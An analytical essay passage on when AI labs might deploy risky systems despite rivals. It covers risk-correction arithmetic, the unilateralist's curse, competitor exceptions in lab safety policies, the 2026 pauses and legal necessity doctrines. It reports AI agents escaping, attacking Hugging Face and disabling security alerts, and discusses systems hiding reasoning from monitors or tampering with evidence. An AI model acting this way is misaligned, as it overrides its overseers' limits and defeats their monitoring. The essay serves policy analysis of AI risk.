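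The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. Most natural lithium is lithium-7, and fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, which then fuels the explosion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this explanation, says that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy, and uses the test as an example of experts leaving something important out of a model even when they knew the stakes were high.

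Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore got similar results with their own software. But scientists knew little about the reaction in early 1954, and their estimate of how often it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July, which may have made the explanation seem plausible. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, but think the real cause may never be fully known.

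The forecast was badly wrong whatever the cause. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the yield was nearly twice the top of that range. A physicist who corrected only the lithium data after the test might have trusted the next forecast too much. An AI lab could make the same mistake by fixing the most obvious cause of an incident without checking that it explained what happened.

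### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we also have to consider what happens if the argument is flawed:

overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a lab estimates the risk of disaster at 5%, based on an argument it is 80% confident is sound. If the argument isn't sound, the lab would put the risk at 25%. Its overall estimate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%. If the lab's break-even risk were 7%, this correction would change its decision from deploying to waiting.

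Ord and colleagues designed the correction mainly for very small risks. They give the example of a report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. They expect the correction to matter little for a risk of around 10%. It matters in the lab's case because the chance of a serious flaw is 20%. If that chance were one in a thousand, the lab's 5% would rise only to 5.02%.

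A 20% chance of a serious flaw in an AI safety argument doesn't seem too high, because the science behind such arguments is much less settled than particle physics, where a safety argument has already turned out to have a gap. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven that took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that observers could exist only where the feared disaster hadn't happened, which made the earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than the collider's safety report had assumed. Their corrected estimate of the danger was still tiny.

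The risk if the argument fails is harder to estimate. Changing it from 25% to 10% lowers the lab's overall risk to 6%, and changing it to 50% raises the overall risk to 14%. The correction can also lower an estimate. If a safety team's argument puts the risk at 30%, the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and the risk would be 5% if it isn't, the overall risk is 25%.

A second argument helps if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound have a 4% chance of both failing, which would lower the lab's 9% to about 5.8%. Two safety cases that rely on reading the system's written reasoning wouldn't be independent, because a system that hid its reasoning could defeat both. A lab must also avoid making the same correction twice. The earlier illustrative lab's 6% risk already included a 20% chance that its alignment methods had failed.

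### When the most optimistic lab decides

Even if every lab's risk estimates are right on average, the lab that decides to deploy may be one whose estimate is too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, but if each relies on personal judgment, the action will happen more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

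Suppose five labs each have a system with a true risk of disaster of 15%, and each deploys if it estimates the risk at below 10%, which we assume is the right limit. Their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A lab then deploys only if its estimate is more than five-sixths of a standard deviation too low, which happens about 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab deploys is 1 − 0.798⁵, or about 68%.

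| How the labs decide | Chance that at least one deploys |
|---|---|
| One lab decides alone | 20% |
| Five labs, independent errors | 68% |
| Five labs, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 49% |
| Five labs use the average of their estimates | 3% |

In this example, the labs that deploy have estimated their risk at about 6.6% on average, less than half the true figure. Their staff could have been honest and careful but unlucky. Estimates of how close the rival is have the same problem, because a lab that thinks the rival is very close is more likely to deploy.

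Pooling estimates works very well in the example, but competing labs may not want to share their evidence, and a rival state almost certainly won't. A lab could instead set itself a stricter limit. If all five labs used a limit of about 4.8%, the chance that any of them deployed would fall back to 20%. If the true risk were only 5%, at least one would still deploy about 96% of the time, so the stricter limit would rarely prevent a worthwhile deployment.

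*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any kind of agent. A rational lab could ask why other labs were holding back and adjust its own estimate of the risk. But it would need to find out their reasons, because they might have the same worries and stronger governments, or might not have a system ready.

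Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people should give some weight to what the rest of the group would do. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support this, as Bostrom and his coauthors concede. People acting alone have sometimes done a great deal of good, as Pasechnik did when he defected and exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Such cases are a good reason not to require agreement for every bold decision, but they are much less persuasive when a mistake could kill everyone.

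### Which way a lab's estimate is biased

The example assumed unbiased estimates, but a lab in a race has reasons to want a low estimate of its risk. Its executives may lose customers, investors or government contracts if they wait. They could also keep retraining and retesting a system until it passes. If an audit detects a particular fault half the time, a system that still has the fault will pass at least one of three independent audits 87.5% of the time.

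Time pressure can lower the risk estimate even if nobody intends it to. In the earlier example, a thorough audit caught dangerous aims five times out of six and a poor one caught them one time in five. If a lab cut its audit short but still assumed the higher detection rate, it would report a 2% risk when the evidence supported 7%. The shorter audit would also be more likely to find nothing, which could make the system look safer.

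Estimates of the same risk can differ widely within one organization, as they did at NASA before the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

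People who work on AI safety could be biased the other way, toward overestimating the risk. Many chose the job because they already thought AI was very dangerous. Their colleagues will blame them if they miss a disaster, but may never learn that a delay they asked for was unnecessary. They could also mistake an AI's clumsiness for hostility. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. Ord and colleagues warn about both kinds of bias, since someone who wants to show that a project is safe or dangerous can build a model that gives the desired answer.

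Developers can also overestimate danger. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and none of the feared large-scale harm followed. This case is a weak guide to systems that could cause a disaster.

If bias lowered all five labs' estimates by three percentage points, the chance that at least one deployed would rise from 68% to about 90%. If bias raised their estimates by three points, the chance would fall to about 38%. We can't assume the two biases cancel out, because executives usually make the final decision, and they can overrule a safety team that is too worried more easily than the team can overrule them.

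A lab could find out which bias is larger by asking product managers and safety staff to predict, before each release, how many minor incidents of a given kind its monitors will catch in the first month. After several releases, the lab would know whose forecasts tended to be too low or too high. A manager who had predicted two incidents and seen twenty would have little reason to trust their own estimate of a 1% chance of disaster, though a good record on minor incidents wouldn't prove that someone could estimate that chance.

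## Competitor exceptions in developers' safety policies

A lab can guard against wishful thinking by deciding, before a rival gets close, how much risk is too much. The leading AI developers have published safety policies partly for this purpose. Several of these policies contain a competitor exception, a clause that relaxes the developer's safeguards because of what another actor is doing. A loose exception can undo the rest of the policy in the situation where a lab would most want to break it.

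### The first clauses

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. Under such a policy, a developer says in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to build without particular safeguards. METR saw that careful developers might stop while careless ones continued, so it suggested an exception, which Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes at length. A developer could continue if it believed the risk from other developers was "unacceptably high" and it had "exhausted other avenues" for preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was "no longer safe". It would also have to keep helping governments impose limits on all developers, including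 itself.

A lab with a two-month lead would struggle to meet these conditions because it could hardly exhaust the alternatives in that time. But METR left developers to judge for themselves whether they had met the conditions.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and Anthropic's own system would help to do so. Anthropic said it might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Of all the clauses, this one comes closest to the choice between deploying a dangerous system and losing to a rival state. But because the emergency is a catastrophe caused by recklessness, a rival state with careful engineers and a plan for conquest wouldn't clearly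 qualify. The clause therefore covers r in the break-even model (the chance that the rival's system causes a disaster) but mostly leaves out L (the loss from rival domination).

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this passage with a footnote whose conditions were much easier to meet, since Anthropic no longer had to claim that its system would help stop anyone. The footnote applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

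The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. If another developer produces a system with dangerous capabilities in one of these areas without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

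A lab with a 5% risk of disaster could not honestly claim to meet the conditions of OpenAI's exception. A forecast that a rival is close isn't the confirmation it requires, and a 5% chance of human extinction would meaningfully increase almost any level of risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, so the exception may change.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This makes sense for safeguards against theft, because expensive security at one lab protects the world much less if spies can steal an equally capable model from another company. The same reasoning is far weaker for safeguards that keep a lab's own system under control.

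In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The promise would not cover a state that wanted to dominate others, but it could cover another American lab, and combining the two labs might lengthen a lead over a foreign rival.

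The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has no competitor exception. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error, but they largely write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so the code might not apply to a lab that gave its system only to an army.

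### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

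The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are strict. For example, once AI can automate the work of a top research team, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should account for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

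In place of the old commitment, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its systems and gives its reasons for going ahead. It must say when a model poses a significant absolute risk (the risk from that model whatever others do), even if the marginal risk (what the model adds to the risk from other developers' systems) is small. A lab under this policy that believed its system carried a 5% chance of disaster would have to say publicly that the risk was significant, though it wouldn't have to give a percentage.

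If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, the report must also cover:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how this comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

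These disclosures are useful, but they leave out most of the information needed for the break-even model. Anthropic could make all four without estimating how likely a rival was to gain a decisive capability or explaining how its own deployment would prevent that.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission. This is the most demanding approval rule in any of the exceptions, and it involves some people who don't run the company day to day.

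Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every model, and it may start using a model internally between reports. It must discuss in its next report whether that decision looks reasonable in hindsight. That could be too late for a system as dangerous inside the lab as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

Outside review has a similar problem. Anthropic must get it only if its trust asks, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, which is half of OpenBrain's lead, and the board can decide before they finish. They see almost everything, but Anthropic may withhold what the law forbids it to share. If the case for deployment rested on secret intelligence about China, the reviewers might not see that intelligence.

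### A duty to delay only while clearly ahead

An appendix to the policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. The most important commitment applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is evidence that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If there is also "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

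OpenBrain would probably fall outside this commitment, because with DeepCent only two months behind, there is no clear evidence that competitors are far away.

Anthropic's appendix also places the burden of proof the opposite way from OpenAI's policy. OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor has done before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Under Anthropic's appendix, uncertainty about competitors can remove the duty to delay. Suppose a lab sees a 10% chance that a rival will soon have a comparable system. That is too low to justify a 5% risk even in case A, where q has to be about 14%, but the lab could easily lack "clear evidence" that no competitor is close.

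Under a second commitment, if all the competitors at this level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary. Under a third, it will try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay. None of these commitments covers a competitor that is both close and careless. In that case, Anthropic must explain its decision and says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it has not promised to.

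| Exception | Trigger | What it allows | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause (2023) | Unacceptable risk from other developers | Further scaling | That it has exhausted the alternatives | The developer, after telling its board and the authorities |
| Anthropic (2023) | A rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Much looser restrictions | That AI would help stop it | Anthropic, after consulting governments |
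| Anthropic (2024) | A competitor at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower safeguards | That Anthropic would add little risk | Anthropic |
| OpenAI (2025) | A competitor with a dangerous system and weaker safeguards | Adjusted safeguards, still stricter than the competitor's | Confirmation, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
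| Google DeepMind | Other developers not adopting similar safeguards | Not adopting some safeguards | Nothing specific | Not stated |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | High risk across the industry | Going ahead partly because marginal risk is low | Four extra analyses | The board and the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |

### When marginal risk is a poor excuse

Judging a model by its marginal risk makes good sense for many kinds of misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI system's help with a cyberattack, and 98 of them could get equally good help from a model they can download free. A lab that withholds its model denies help to only two of them. Its safeguards may be expensive and achieve little until the free model's developer adds safeguards too.

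Loss of control is different, because one lab's system can escape whether or not another lab's system does. Suppose other developers' systems create a 10% chance of disaster and a lab adds a system with an independent 5% chance. The total rises to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), so the marginal risk is 4.5 percentage points, nearly all of the system's absolute risk. If the disaster is extinction, that amounts to about 370 million expected deaths. The lab would not be excused for adding this risk just because other developers cause most of the danger.

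Shared causes of failure reduce the marginal risk somewhat. The illustrative lab's 6% risk, described earlier, came mostly from a 20% chance that its alignment methods had failed. If a competitor has a system with the same risk and relies on the same methods, adding the lab's system still raises the combined chance of disaster by more than four percentage points, from about 6% to about 10%. The lab's marginal risk becomes negligible only if the other systems are almost certain to cause a disaster, or would fail in exactly the same cases as its own.

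Every lab can also use this argument to excuse itself by citing the others. If three labs each run an independent 5% risk, each can say that the other two already impose almost 10%. Together they impose about 14%. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" should rule out this circular reasoning, since all three risks are avoidable if the labs could agree to stop. A lab would need to show that its competitors would go ahead even if it held back.

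Reducing the danger from the rival can justify deployment, but this is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. If we ignore the harm of rival domination, a lab whose system carries a 5% risk of disaster would have to cut a rival's 10% risk to about 5.3% to keep the total at 10%. Anthropic's 2023 clause applied only if AI would help stop the rogue state. The later exceptions dropped this condition. Dropping it makes sense for misuse, but not for a system that could cause a disaster on its own.

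### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, defends version 3 on the grounds that the old policy had design faults. He does not claim that today's models are very dangerous or that Anthropic has only just discovered how unlikely strict regulation is. He thinks the old policy worked fairly well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. For example, it pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together on stopping users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done so to the same degree without it.

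The problem was the old policy's higher targets. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models reached certain capabilities, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He thought a pause on that scale would be a mistake unless the other developers paused too, and that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity.

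He also says the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessments. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could be extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A developer has less reason to play down a high risk in its own assessments if reporting it doesn't automatically require a pause.

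Karnofsky's most important argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a developer can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince most people that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that a model was unlikely to help novices make dangerous weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks that if one of them stopped on its own during that time, governments and competitors would mostly accuse it of raising a false alarm.

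A 5% risk of disaster would probably fall in the grey zone. The evidence for 5% might look much like the evidence for 1% or 15%, and a skeptical official could dismiss all three. Karnofsky is therefore right that a lone pause might not persuade anyone, but a pause can also reduce risk directly. In the example above, a lab that held back would remove 4.5 percentage points of risk even if every other developer ignored it. His argument is strongest for expensive safeguards that do little unless others adopt them, and weakest for a system that could cause a disaster by itself.

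He wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He can also imagine a future in which stopping alone to raise the alarm is the best option, but he objects to promising in advance to do so.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics who say Anthropic broke a promise can quote its own documents. The changelog describes the 2024 version as keeping the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The introduction to version 3.4 says the previous policy committed Anthropic to acceptable levels of absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that every version warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic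 is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

Anthropic's old commitment came with an exception, so nobody should have read it as unconditional. But the exception applied only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic gave up the commitment while saying that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. People have a fair complaint if they took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because they believed the company would stop when its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that a change made calmly and with reasons is better than one made at the last possible moment, which might have started a race to the bottom. He also thinks no frontier company would have stopped for long because of such a policy, which would mean the old promise was already less reliable than it seemed.

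The episode makes any lab's written limit less reassuring. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could change an inconvenient policy during a crisis without warning the public first.

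### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would "actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of such a policy. OpenAI's actions tested this prediction within six months. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored the jobs as it secured them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

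On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

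Here a written policy helped slow a leading developer, although a supporter of Karnofsky's prediction could say that two weeks isn't a significant amount. OpenAI had also just suffered a very public failure. The attack on Hugging Face took at least part of the danger out of the grey zone, because nobody could dismiss it as speculation. The 11-day stop in September also followed an escape, and OpenAI said the stop came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

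Anthropic's main delay is better evidence of restraint that wasn't forced by an accident. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said it did so mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and not because of a security incident or a credible fear of one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

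The six-week delay may hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, notes that smaller-scale work is continuing and will let Anthropic recover some of the lost time, though Amodei says far from all of it. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, were up about 11% on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes. The company also says it has moved dozens of specialists to security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number of fixes suggests that the delay was useful and that those systems needed a lot of work.

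The pauses are much weaker evidence of what either lab would do if a rival state were about to win. No rival was known to be close to a decisive capability in 2026, so q was probably low, and a lab with a low q should wait even if it would deploy at once in case A. A lab that would never accept a 5% risk and a lab that would accept one as soon as China got close could both have behaved as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The pauses are good evidence that the companies can bear some commercial losses for safety, but a lab loses far less from a few weeks' delay than it would expect to lose if a rival gained a decisive capability.

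### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Among lab chief executives, Amodei has made the most detailed case for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by controlling other people's computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

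Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei said the plan would give developers time for safety work while preserving the United States' lead.

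That condition may leave too little time. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but according to Profile.ru, he puts the lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months at best. Even a slowdown that used up the whole lead could therefore fall short of one extra year, unless Chinese labs also slowed down, either by agreement or because they had less to copy, as ChinaTalk expects. Anthropic's six weeks would use between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if every other American lab did the same and China did not slow down.

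In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that it was undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could build the technology safely.

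Taken literally, this promise has no competitor exception, so a lab that concluded it could not build AI safely would have to stop even if China was close behind. But Amodei doesn't say what chance of disaster would count as unsafe, and a lab could call a 5% risk safe enough when weighed against a Chinese victory. He also objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, like a roll of the dice, because developers can change it by how they build and test their systems. This is true and a good argument for taking more time, but it doesn't help a lab that has already done what it can in the time available and must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

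thezvi, a frequent critic of the labs, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't. Karnofsky's experience supports the second doubt. If deciding that AI is unsafe means shutting down Anthropic's main business, people there will again feel strong pressure to decide that it is safe. thezvi also thinks China is a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei does, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of his opposition really depends on China.

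Amodei has proposed laws that would require more than Anthropic does voluntarily. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language report, says he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successor. Anthropic calls its own rule experimental, so it could lengthen the wait. Still, the gap between the wait Anthropic accepts alone and the one Amodei wants for all developers is a fairly clear measure of how much competition limits the company's caution.

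Amodei also wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. An American lab could then no longer approve its own competitor exception.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model was doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

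This pledge has no exception for competitors either, but it leaves the same gap as Amodei's. A lab that deploys a system with a 5% chance of escaping control may sincerely believe it isn't giving up control, since it sees a 95% chance of keeping it.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress toward a threshold by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower figure means better predictions. Developers already track perplexity during training, so a lab might notice that a model is approaching a threshold before the model is finished.

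Using perplexity as a measure also has serious weaknesses. Pachocki, who introduced the idea on November 22, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains a model gets from reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity but differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

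In September, OpenAI argued that shared standards would let developers be careful without losing ground, and that a lab that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. But its proposal relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. As Diario TI points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. A secret state project would be the hardest developer to check and the least likely to publish its models' perplexity. The proposal also doesn't specify whether other labs would still have to stay below a threshold if such a project crossed it first.

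## What proof to require before accepting the judgment

A lab that wants to deploy a dangerous system because a rival state is close to a decisive capability is asking others to trust its judgment. Courts and regulators already decide when an emergency excuses a dangerous act, and three of their rules help determine what the lab should have to prove.

### Necessity in international law

A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes plead necessity. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, allows this only if the act:

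- is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril"; and
- doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the states that the obligation protects, or of the international community as a whole.

Even then, the plea fails if the obligation itself rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency. If another lawful option exists, the state has to use it, even if it costs more. The state may act on uncertain evidence, but it has to establish that the danger is real, and it isn't the sole judge of whether it has done so.

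In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's environmental justification for abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube. The court wasn't convinced that this was Hungary's only option, and found that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. Britain had a much better case in 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other methods failed, the government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

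Article 25 applies to states, so the lab's government would have to plead necessity. It would need to show that it couldn't have met the threat by patching likely targets, using the system for only a few tasks or arranging a short pause. It would also have to explain why a 7% chance of extinction didn't seriously impair the interests of every other country. It could reply that waiting would endanger those countries even more, but in the earlier comparison of ethical theories, deploying left people outside the alliance slightly worse off.

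### Necessity in criminal law

Criminal law has a similar defense for individuals, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* section follows the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. It justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an imminent harm, if that harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. A person can't use the defense if another law deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. Someone who was reckless or negligent in causing the emergency, or in judging what it required, loses the defense against charges that require only recklessness or negligence.

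Under the Model Penal Code, a judge or jury decides which harm was greater, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022). A lab's sincere belief that the rival was the greater danger would therefore not be enough for a choice-of-evils defense, and a lab that had cut its safety audit short could lose the defense because it judged carelessly. Eight weeks' warning wouldn't automatically rule the defense out. *Choice of Evils in Colorado* quotes a court's view that imminence depends on the circumstances, not on "the clock or the calendar". But a lab with that much time can ask the authorities for help, which a freezing hiker usually can't.

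The lab couldn't count on the necessity defense in an American court. Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact it, and that the other states restrict it heavily. For example, the *Competing harms* section of the Maine Criminal Code requires the harm to be both physical and imminent.

### Emergency use of medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let people use an unapproved drug or vaccine in an emergency. Officials first have to declare that an actual or potential emergency justifies it. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the government may then authorize a product only if it concludes that:

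- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
- it is reasonable to believe, from all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks; and
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) call this a low bar, because ordinary drug approval requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Later protections partly make up for the low bar. As far as the emergency allows, patients must be told about the risks and their right to refuse, and harmful effects must be monitored. The government has to publish its reasons, review the authorization periodically and revise or revoke it if necessary.

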